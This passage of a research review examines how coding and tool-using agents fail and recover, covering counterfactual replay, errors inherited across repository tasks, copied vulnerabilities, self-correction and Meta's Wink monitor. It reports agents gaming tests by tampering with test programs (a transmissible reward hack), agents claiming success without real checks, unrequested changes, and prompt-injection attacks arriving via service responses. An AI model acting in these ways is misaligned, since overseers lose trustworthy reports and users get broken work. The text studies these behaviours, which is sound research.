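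*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labeling a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. One study it discusses identified 14 types of failure from 150 runs and reported that one of them, poor verification, was also common in successful runs.

Counting labels across many logs doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined recorded attacks on agents to see how the hostile text had reached them. In 84.9% of successful attacks, it came in a response from an outside service. That share alone doesn't show that services were the most dangerous route, because the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified. After adjustment for the type of attack and the harmful behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval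 from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show whether services were more or less dangerous than other routes.

Language models are also poor at identifying the step that people labeled as decisive. *DoVer* (2025) reports that GPT-5 identified the labeled step only about 20% of the time in logs from multi-agent systems. Some of these logs contain several attempts at the task, and more than one step may be a reasonable answer.

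### Replaying the suspect step

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. A researcher restores the files and the conversation to their state just before the suspect step, replaces the agent's action, and lets the same agent finish the task. As a control, the researcher repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. Each version is run several times because the agent may act differently each time.

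Suppose the agent in the failed hotel run opened `invoice.py` at step 2 and edited it at step 6. The table gives invented results for ten continuations of each kind.

| Step | Replacement action | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open `dates.py` | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50 points |
| 6 | Print the result of `count_nights` | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 60 points |

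In the control, the agent opens the wrong file at step 2 and still recovers in three of ten continuations. Opening the right file raises the success rate to 80%, so the estimated effect is 50 percentage points. Without the control, the effect would seem to be 80 points, because the recorded run failed. The control also shows that the error at step 2 did not make failure inevitable. By step 6, the agent recovers in only one of ten attempts.

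Ten continuations still leave a lot of uncertainty. If both actions at step 2 were equally good, a gap of 50 percentage points or more would appear by chance in roughly one experiment in 20. Someone who tested every step of a 20-step run this way would find, on average, about one such gap even if no step mattered.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose its action again at the suspect step, instead of choosing a replacement for it, and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. The method can also divide responsibility for a failure among steps that matter only in combination. So far, it has been validated only on artificial examples with known causes.

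### What the control reveals

Canale and Soulis (2026) used this test in *ReplayRCA* to measure how well models diagnose failures. The failed runs came from a simulated online shop, where small models issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. Each diagnosing model read a complete failed run and chose one step to change and a replacement action. The researchers restored the simulation and checked that every tool result before that step matched the recording. The original agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. They call the second set a "paired placebo" and the difference between the two success rates "causal repair".

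Across 62 failed runs, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku scored 47.4 at the highest setting. The five runs that no model repaired may each contain several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct.

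The placebo mattered because agents often recovered without help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, even though the runs had been selected for being hard to recover from. Only 3.5% succeeded from just before the first irreversible action. The chance of recovery depends on where a run restarts, so the placebo has to start at the same step as the repair. Claude Fable 5.1's replacements led to success slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (47.7% against 45.5%), but Fable scored lower (36.1 points against 42.9) because the agent recovered by itself more often from the steps Fable chose.

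The failures of a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, were harder to study. It made 210 first attempts at similar tasks, and only three of its failures recurred when it tried the task again. Even in those three, replaying its own action led to success in 60% to 80% of continuations. Someone reading the logs could still have found an error in each failure and blamed it.

### A working repair may not identify the original error

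One of the 62 runs lasted 44 steps and failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent succeeded in one of five continuations with its original email, in all five with seven of the new emails, and in four of five with the other two. Two other models made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none after its original step. When Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

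Repairs at steps 34 and 43 both worked, so a successful repair doesn't identify a single origin of the failure. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this. In their example, an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and a single action at either step could save the run.

The problem is worse in a repository, where one edit can contain the entire fix. Supplying that edit at almost any step could make a failed run succeed, whatever had gone wrong before. A test of an early error should therefore correct that error and give the agent as little other help as possible.

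Always naming the last step is a shortcut in benchmarks that rely on labels, and replay exposes it. Canale and Soulis cite research in which this answer matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases. In their own test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to replace and 28.1 when it had to replace the last one.

A second test measured whether models could prevent a failure rather than explain it afterward. The models watched each run as it unfolded, without knowing how it would end, and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the same 62 runs fell to 30.6 points. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between the two.

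### Replay on software tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use replay to train agents to repair repositories. Ordinary training of this kind gives the agent one signal at the end of a run, based on whether its patch passes the tests, and all the steps share the credit or blame. Their method picks up to four steps where the model was uncertain, favoring steps that change files. At each one, it restores the repository, makes the agent take a different action, and lets it continue once. The credit for the original action is the original run's result minus the new run's result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

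In one training run, the agent read a test file at step 3, found the setting responsible for a precision bug and fixed it. In the alternative run, it opened the documentation, didn't find the right setting, and failed, so the original action received a credit of 1. In another case, the agent failed because of a typo in an error message. An alternative edit happened to contain the right message and passed, so the original edit received a credit of −1.

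Li and colleagues warn that a single pair of continuations like these does not establish what an individual action contributed. Training can use such noisy comparisons because it draws on up to 96,000 of them. Trained this way, Qwen3-14B solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware. The gain suggests the comparisons are informative on average, but it doesn't show that any particular one is correct.

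Most of the alternative actions made no difference to the result. In a sample of 20,000 comparisons, 88% of the alternatives were valid. The average credits imply that about 23% of the valid ones led to a different result from the original run, and nine in ten of those changes were from success to failure. Some of the changes would have happened by chance.

A test that fails at random could make a harmless action look like the cause of a failure, so the researchers first ran each task's correct solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders. They dropped the tasks whose test results varied, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one source and 9.4% from another. They also froze the versions of downloadable packages and replayed recorded responses from websites.

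### Four ways to change the history

Replacing an action changes everything that follows it. A researcher can also restore a later point in the run and change only the text that the agent reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four such manipulations. The table shows how each one applies to a false note about `invoice.py` in the hotel run.

| Manipulation | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | The note now correctly names `count_nights` | Whether the agent does better without the error in its context |
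| Changed source | The same false note comes from the user instead of the agent | Whether the agent trusts its own claims more |
| Length-matched filler | Harmless text of the same length replaces the agent's earlier work | Whether a long history is harmful whatever it contains |
| Injected error | The false note appears in a run that had no such error | Whether the error is enough to cause harm |

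Injecting an error and removing one can lead to different conclusions. An injected error may cause a run that was going well to fail, while removing the same error from a failed run may not make it succeed, because the agent has also made other mistakes. Sinha and colleagues used both methods in their running-sum task.

In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected wrong claims from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The experiment used short mathematics and logic problems, but it suggests a risk for coding agents. In *XYEval*, agents often restated a user's wrong suggestion as their own idea, which may have made them less likely to question it.

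In another cited experiment, models played repeated games in which they could cooperate or not. Replacing most of the game history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. This suggests that the history's content, and not only its length, had reduced cooperation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not run, an experiment that would start from the same restored states and compare the effects of errors, their source and the length of the history.

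### What the agent reads and what it has changed

Changing the history doesn't undo the agent's edits. If the agent has only read `invoice.py` and drawn the wrong conclusion, repairing the history removes the error. Once the agent has edited the file, the same repair leaves a correct diagnosis in the history while the file still subtracts a night. An agent that hadn't made the error would never have reached that state, so continuing from it would not show how the run would have gone without the error.

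Three comparisons separate the effects of an early error. Rewinding the run to just before the error and replacing the erroneous step measures the total effect. Repairing the history but keeping the edited file measures the effect of the agent reading the error in its history, once the file is already damaged. Undoing the edit but keeping the history measures the effect of the changed file. Researchers have also used this last approach with repositories inherited from earlier tasks.

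The two partial effects may not add up to the total. An agent with a correct history might notice the bad edit and undo it, so repairing the history alone could be enough. If the files are repaired but the old diagnosis is still in the history, the agent might make the same edit again, in which case undoing it would not help.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

All of these tests assume that the restored run starts from the same state as the original. Researchers often check this with a hash, a short code computed from the saved data, because identical data always produce the same code. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether matching hashes were enough to confirm this. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model was involved.

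Five restored copies of each state had identical hashes and behaved identically to one another in all 24 states. But they behaved differently from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved data lacked only the program's position in its stream of random numbers. The live run had already used part of that stream, while the copies started from the beginning, so the copies all encountered the same tool failures, which differed from those in the live run. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the earlier actions also worked.

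The final grades were the same in every case because the program retried any call that failed, so comparing only grades would have hidden the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change a language model's behavior, but a coding agent might react to an extra failed command by looking for a bug that isn't there.

The language model may also be impossible to replay exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, the text differed in all four comparisons. Researchers can then only try to reproduce the range of outcomes, which requires repeated continuations and a control with the original history.

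None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss has a reported measurement of how often restored runs match live ones. This applies to the compaction experiments by Min and colleagues, who rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded code. They checked that the code was identical, but not that it produced the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in a few small tests of the same environment, so there is no specific reason to doubt the results of Min and colleagues.

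### Planting one error in a successful run

Researchers can create a failure whose cause they know instead of searching a failed run for its cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. Its 12,326 failed runs come from 26 benchmarks and include text, images and video. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the text runs, the benchmark keeps an injected error only if it turns success into failure. The step where researchers injected the error is then labeled as the decisive step, so no one has to infer it from the log.

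The benchmark leaves out every error from which the agent recovered, so it is useful for testing whether a model can find a known error but not for estimating how often errors cause failure. Some of the failures may also be due to chance rather than the planted error, as may failures in *XYEval* on tasks that a model had already solved.

Researchers who plant an error can also draw a conclusion that their experiment doesn't support. *SSCBench*, by He and colleagues, examines the claim that an agent relied on a false tool result despite evidence against it. The claim holds only if the agent saw the evidence before it first used the false result. In one of the benchmark's four kinds of fault, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again.

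The error spread in 101 of 141 runs, meaning that agents relied on the false report. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agents never saw the unchanged reservation. They had seen it before relying on the report in only 17, so only those 17 runs show agents relying on the report despite evidence against it.

The difference is clearest between individual models. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked up the reservation, so those runs can't show whether it would have ignored the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in only one. A score based only on how often each model repeated the error would not distinguish models that didn't check the reservation from models that checked it but didn't believe the result.

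He and colleagues then removed a cue that had encouraged agents to look up the reservation. Agents looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never saw the evidence in time. They relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76. The tasks involved customer service, but the same question would remain if a coding agent reported a successful edit without opening the file.

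## Errors left in the repository for later tasks

A run ends when the agent submits its code, but an error in that code stays in the repository. The next task usually begins in a new conversation, with no record of how the existing code was written. The new agent may therefore treat faulty code as a sound starting point.

Suppose the hotel project accepts the wrong fix to `invoice.py`, and a user later asks for a cleaning schedule. A new agent finds `count_nights`, which still returns three for the October stay, and uses it to build the schedule. If the agent reads `invoice.py` first, it may copy the rule that subtracts a night. To get the schedule right, the agent would have to question code that nobody has asked it to check.

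*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from unidiff, a Python library that reads lists of code changes. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. It split the string into lines and lost the line-break characters, so its code failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent had to make another part of the library accept strings, working in a new session. It read the faulty function, reused the same method and failed again. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' version of the first change.

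### What the 51% in BOBA-Bench counts

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models on long series of tasks like these. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the results, and the chain continues even if the tests fail.

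According to the paper's summary, agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of 20-request chains. A chain counts as complete if the code passes every hidden test after the 20th request. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of completing each request, it would get all 20 right in about 36% of chains (0.95²⁰), which is lower than the reported 51%.

The 51% includes chains in which the agent failed a request or broke earlier work but repaired the damage by the end. The formula doesn't allow for repairs, so its result should be compared with the 39% of chains that had no failure at any point. Cuadron and Gupta also calculated the share of flawless chains that a constant failure rate would produce for each of the ten models, and every prediction was within three percentage points of the actual share. As with the steps of a single run, a low share of flawless chains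 is therefore not evidence that one error makes another more likely.

Within the chains, agents completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model. The drop from 95% overstates how often agents introduced new failures, because a request counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request still fails. One unrepaired error can therefore make many later requests count as incomplete. Agents introduced a new failure in only about 9% of requests.

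After rerunning doubtful cases, a judge model attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to the hidden tests rather than the agents, because the tests were stricter than the written request or contradicted it.

### The same request on sound and broken code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether one error leads to others by giving agents the same request on different starting code. In cases where an agent had submitted a faulty change as finished, they let it continue with the next request. They then gave the same model that request on the developers' own code. The table shows how often the tests for the new request failed, excluding tests that were already failing.

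| Model | On the developers' code | After the agent's unnoticed error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. A cruder comparison of requests that followed a failure with requests that followed a success gave gaps of 18 points for Fable 5 and 24 for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the same requests after a failure and after a success removed about nine points from each gap, probably because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder.

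In this experiment, the agents continued the conversation in which they had made the error, so the harm could have come from the conversation rather than the code. To check, the researchers also had the agents work on the same broken code in a new conversation. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 failed about as often as before, and Fable 5's failure rate rose by 4.1 points. Starting a new conversation did not help because the repository still contained the error.

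Agents rarely repaired old errors by themselves. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Failures became more common as unrepaired errors accumulated. Fable 5 failed 13% of requests when one earlier error remained unrepaired, 36% when two did, and more than 90% when five or more did. Differences in difficulty between projects probably explain part of this rise.

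A new conversation can also lead an agent to damage correct code. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added some decorators, which are wrappers that modify a Python function, to meet a request. In a later session, it had to change them so that users could combine them. It searched the project's history for behavior it needed to preserve, saw that the decorators were new, and redesigned them, which made two tests for the earlier request fail. Breaking existing behavior was the most common type of first failure in a chain, and the failing tests nearly always belonged to an earlier request.

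### Correcting the repository between bugs

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) used shorter chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Its 304 bugs come from 54 Python projects. In one condition, the developers' fixes replaced the agent's earlier work before each new bug. In the other, the agent continued from its own patches. Seven models, each tested with three ways of managing context, solved an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they continued from their own patches.

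| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

The first bug had the same starting code in both conditions, and the success rates on it were nearly the same. Later bugs were easier than the first when the earlier fixes were correct, so the decline on inherited code didn't happen because the later bugs were harder. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next raised the average only from 36.5% to 36.9%.

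Jin and colleagues also estimated how many individual failures came from the inherited code. For each of 663 failures on second and third bugs, they checked whether the same model had solved the same bug when it started from the corrected code. The model had done so in 318 cases (48%), and they attribute those 318 failures to the accumulated state of the repository.

That attribution is too strong, because each bug had only one run per condition. As with the previously solved tasks in *XYEval*, some of these results would have differed by chance even if the starting code had been the same. The large difference between the two success rates is good evidence that inherited code does harm, but the 48% doesn't measure how often it does.

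Among later failures that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, missing changes were the cause about nine times as often as unwanted ones. In one chain from the medical imaging library MONAI, the developers had changed five files to fix a bug. The agent changed only the two files named in the issue, and a later test failed even though the agent's next fix was correct. In another project, an agent rewrote three unrelated files, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

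A missing change isn't always the agent's error. Later tests may depend on code that the developers reorganized in a way not described in the issue. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't infer such requirements. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains for this reason, so the problem should affect their results less.

### Untidy code or broken behavior

Inherited code could be harmful because it is hard to understand and extend, or because it already does the wrong thing. Programmers call the extra work that a quick solution causes later "technical debt", and the term often refers to untidy code that works. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need agent-written code that passes its tests.

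In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) produced such code with a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the existing tests and had not already fixed the benchmark's bug. The same model then tried to fix that bug in both its own version and the developers' version.

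Across four models and four benchmarks, the resolve rate was lower on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It was higher in three and the same in one. The largest gain, 6.2 points, came from one extra success among 16 tasks. Each model made only one attempt per condition, and all four, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Changes to how a function checks its input or handles errors helped predict which version of the inherited code led to success, while standard measures of complexity and length did not. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the developers' version stopped with an error. When only one version led to success, the odds that it was the developers' were 1.8 times as high if the agent had made such a change. A judge model could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes,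 leaving most unexplained. Still, the finding suggests that some of the agent's code passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' code in ways the tests did not cover.

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 series of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems with two models attempted each later task starting from the developers' code and starting from their own earlier code. Their success rate was on average 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. On the first task, where the starting code was identical, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the runs that would continue from the systems' own code, so ordinary variation between runs can't account for the later loss.

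In about two thirds of the later tasks, the inherited code already failed tests from an earlier task. On these tasks, the agents' success rate was 7.6 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the rate was only 1.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The table compares these results with those of the other two teams.

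| Study | Inherited code | Success on the next task, relative to developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Passes the existing tests | −13.1 to +6.2 points |
| Pan and colleagues | Passes all earlier tests | −1.4 points |
| Pan and colleagues | Fails some earlier tests | −7.6 points |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Passes all earlier tests | −3.6 to +0.8 points |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Contains an unnoticed failure | −19.4 to −8.7 points |

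In the two more recent studies, broken behavior caused most of the harm, and later tasks went nearly as well when they started from an agent's working code as from the developers' code. Untidy code may still do slight harm. Pan and colleagues say they can rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but on a score that requires the earlier tests to keep passing as well as success on the new task. For success on the new task alone, a loss of up to four points is consistent with their data.

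The stricter score also makes the harm from broken code look larger. Across all later tasks, agents scored 14.0 points lower on it when they started from their own code, partly because an inherited failure counts against the agent even if it completes the new task. The agents could not see the failing tests, and nobody had asked them to fix the earlier work. They ended with all tests passing in only 1.9% of the tasks that began with inherited failures.

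A change can pass its tests and still be incomplete. In another case from SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has some older names. The developers defined replacements for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on their definitions, so eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version, where the names did not exist. The developers had written that code to fit their own solution, so the comparison was not entirely fair to the agent.

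*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-STEP, a benchmark of 168 tasks made from 963 code changes. It reports that testing each change in isolation overstates agents' success by up to 20 points compared with testing the changes in sequence. Agents also wrote more complex code than the developers did, but the results don't show whether that complexity caused the failures. The inherited code may not account for the whole gap, because the two settings also differ in how the agent receives its requests and what it remembers.

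### Why agents build on their own mistakes

Agents discover some inherited errors quickly. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines outdated lines in repository files that contain instructions for agents. Agents ran an outdated test command almost every time, but they usually recovered and completed the task. Recovering took extra work, which recurs each time an agent follows the same line. The paper covers only three cases, so other outdated instructions could do more damage.

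Faulty code often produces no such warning. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that passed those tests failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, almost as often as submissions overall (8.6%). *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which covers 69 series of larger tasks in nine programming languages, also finds that failing agents often report success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

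A second agent was not a reliable reviewer either. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models equal numbers of correct and faulty implementations, and the models' judgments were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The other three, all GPT models, caught more of the faulty code but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. This was a hard test, because an agent had already submitted every faulty implementation as finished. Reviewers would probably do better with mistakes that nobody had tried to remove.

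### One verdict from outside

In another experiment, after each failed request the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it got one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The ten gains ranged from 1 to 22 points, and seven were statistically clear. The repairs also required 47 to 294 more model calls per chain and raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test by 3 to 9 points.

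A separate test with five models measured the effect on the next request. After one message with almost no information, the models repaired 29% to 45% of their errors. The next request failed in 3% to 12% of cases when the repair worked, compared with 23% to 31% when it did not. This comparison overstates the benefit of the repairs, because the errors an agent can fix tend to come from easier tasks. A fairer estimate averages over all cases, including unsuccessful repairs. By that measure, the message lowered the next request's failure rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points, which is still a substantial gain.

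GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their errors after one message that didn't name the failing tests, and 54% to 59% after eight. One message that named the tests helped about as much as three that didn't. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two points.

### Vulnerabilities as templates

Agents can also inherit security holes, which ordinary tests often miss. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents copy such holes into new code. In each of 96 tasks, an agent had to write a web application in a repository that already contained other, independent applications. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the existing applications and kept the task identical.

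They also prepared 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed code at the site of a known memory error and asked the agent to write it again. The two tasks in a pair differed in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. For example, one version might include a check that the program stays within its reserved memory, which the other lacked.

Insecure neighboring code lowered the share of correct and secure web applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with no neighboring code. In the C and C++ projects, the share of secure implementations was 35.4 points lower with insecure similar code than with secure similar code. These figures exaggerate the contrast between the settings because their baselines differ. But even with secure code as the baseline in both, the largest gap for any model was 12.5 points in the web tasks and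 49.0 in the C and C++ projects. The web applications were unrelated to the neighboring code, whereas the existing C and C++ code was a natural example to follow when writing the missing piece.

Existing insecure code had little effect on new applications that could not have the same type of flaw. This control suggests that agents copied particular patterns rather than just becoming careless in a bad repository. New web applications were also more secure with secure neighboring code than with no neighboring code. Instructions to follow the existing style increased the copying, and security warnings reduced it but did not stop it.

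When the researchers later asked the agents to review their vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. These answers came afterward, so they don't show that the agents knew about the flaw while writing the code. An agent may be able to recognize a flaw and still write it when it has existing code to follow. The agents reviewed only vulnerable code, so the 69.9% figure doesn't measure how often they would mistakenly flag safe code.

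### Copying from other agents

Agents that share code can pick up bad methods from one another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models that learned to pass tests by interfering with the testing program instead of solving the task. They then gave other models ten of these submissions as examples for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used one such trick in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 used it in 0.4%. The tricks also spread through shared memory and written plans. Code review reduced the number that reached the final result, but reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions too.

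## What helps an agent recover

To recover from an early error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, correct the beliefs and files the error affected, and check the repair against evidence that doesn't depend on the original error. The table applies these tasks to the hotel run in which the agent edited `invoice.py` to subtract a night.

| Task | Successful recovery | How it can fail |
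|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agent sees that the calendar still shows three nights | It looks only at the invoice, which shows two |
| Find the cause | It traces the number to `count_nights` | It adds a second correction to `calendar.py` |
| Undo the effects | It repairs `count_nights` and removes the subtraction from `invoice.py` | It leaves the subtraction in place, so the guest pays for one night |
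| Check the repair | It compares both the invoice and the calendar with the dates of the stay | It checks only the calendar, which now shows two nights |

An agent can diagnose an error well but revise its plan poorly. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models faulty plans for simulated tool use and scored the diagnosis and the revised plan separately. For recent errors, GPT-5.2 scored 82 out of 100 on diagnosis but 41 on the revised plan, partly because the second score penalizes unnecessary changes and extra steps. The model still completed 93% of the tasks, so a high success rate can hide weak recovery.

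Missing checks are a common problem in software work. In *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two engineers reviewed 257 failed runs, 102 of them from SWE-bench. They attributed 83 failures to insufficient validation, more than to any other cause.

### Errors in the agent's own reasoning

A model may overlook a wrong claim because the claim appears in its own reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics and logic problems in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems where the model continued for two turns without correcting the claim. In some conditions, they then repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. Finally, they asked the model to audit its reasoning. The table shows how often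 the model explicitly rejected the claim, with 30 problems per row.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, math | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
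| gpt-oss-20B, math | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant increase of 23 to 93 percentage points. This range uses the best label for each combination, so it overstates the benefit of choosing one label in advance.

For Qwen2.5-72B, adding a second copy of the claim to the model's own reasoning raised the rate only from 17% to 23%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. Telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%. In *XYEval*, however, general warnings about bad advice did little for agents on SWE-bench Verified.

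Models that flagged more errors did not clearly give better answers. When asked to audit their reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B already reached the right final answer on 77% and 70% of the math problems, usually without mentioning the mistake. None of the outside labels changed these rates significantly.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the errors were planted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that 14 models without special training in reasoning failed to correct 64.5% of the planted errors that they could correct when a user made them. For the models' own errors, it could establish only that they knew enough to catch at least 4% to 11%.

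These results suggest an experiment in which a scaffold copies a coding agent's diagnosis into a separate note and asks the agent to check it. Explicitly rejecting a diagnosis may matter more in a repository than in arithmetic, because the agent has to know which edits to undo. But Chen and colleagues did not test code, and they knew which claim was wrong. Their main tests used only wrong claims, so the results don't show how often relabeling would make a model reject a correct diagnosis. Models trained to reason at length may gain less from relabeling. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every wrong claim even without a new label, although another reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, improved by 30 points.

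### Corrections in real coding sessions

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system that monitors Meta's coding agents while developers use them. It looks for three classes of misbehavior:

- **Specification drift:** ignoring the user's instructions or making changes that nobody requested.
- **Reasoning problems:** mainly loops, such as repeatedly reading an unchanged file.
- **Tool call failures:** repeatedly calling tools with wrong or missing arguments, or ignoring failed calls.

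Language-model classifiers found at least one of these in 29% of about 42,800 trajectories from real use.

At fixed intervals, a separate model reads the trajectory so far and reports any misbehavior. The scaffold then adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. In one session, a user asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the changes itself. After the correction specified the tool and setting, the agent used them. Because the agent keeps working during each check, it sometimes recovers before a correction arrives.

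In deployment, agents recovered in 91% of 5,194 trajectories with one correction and in 79% of 5,360 with several. A language model judged recovery by whether the misbehavior had stopped and the agent had made progress within the next 15 steps. These figures have no control condition, so they include agents that would have recovered without a correction. The 91% is also inflated because an agent that ignores its first correction is likely to receive another, which moves it out of the group with only one.

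Two controlled comparisons found smaller effects. In the first, Wink monitored a random subset of trajectories without correcting them. It flagged misbehavior in 18.6% of its checks on that subset, compared with 15.1% when it also made corrections. Wink's own detector produced both figures, and several checks could come from the same trajectory, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance test suggests.

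In the second comparison, a 15-day trial, half of the traffic received corrections. The corrections lowered the share of tool calls that failed from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session by 5.3%, and the number of times engineers stepped in by 4.2%. These averages include sessions that needed no correction, so they understate the effect on sessions that did. Neither comparison measured whether the finished code was correct.

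In a hand-labeled sample of trajectories where the agent did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the correction (37%). Other trajectories ended too early (22%) or ran into tool or development environment failures (19%).

Wink would probably miss the error in the hotel run. The agent that edits `invoice.py` misdiagnoses the problem, but it follows the user's suggestion, calls its tools correctly and does not loop, so it shows none of the signs that Wink detects.

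### When to step in

An agent doesn't need outside correction if it is about to recover by itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of recovery in 1,259 trajectories. The agents used websites and desktop applications and were not coding agents. The paper defines an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, and recognition as the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or clearly tries to correct it. An agent self-recovers if it resolves the error through its own reasoning and actions, even if it doesn't go on to complete the task.

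In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the form. It recognized the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's website three steps after that.

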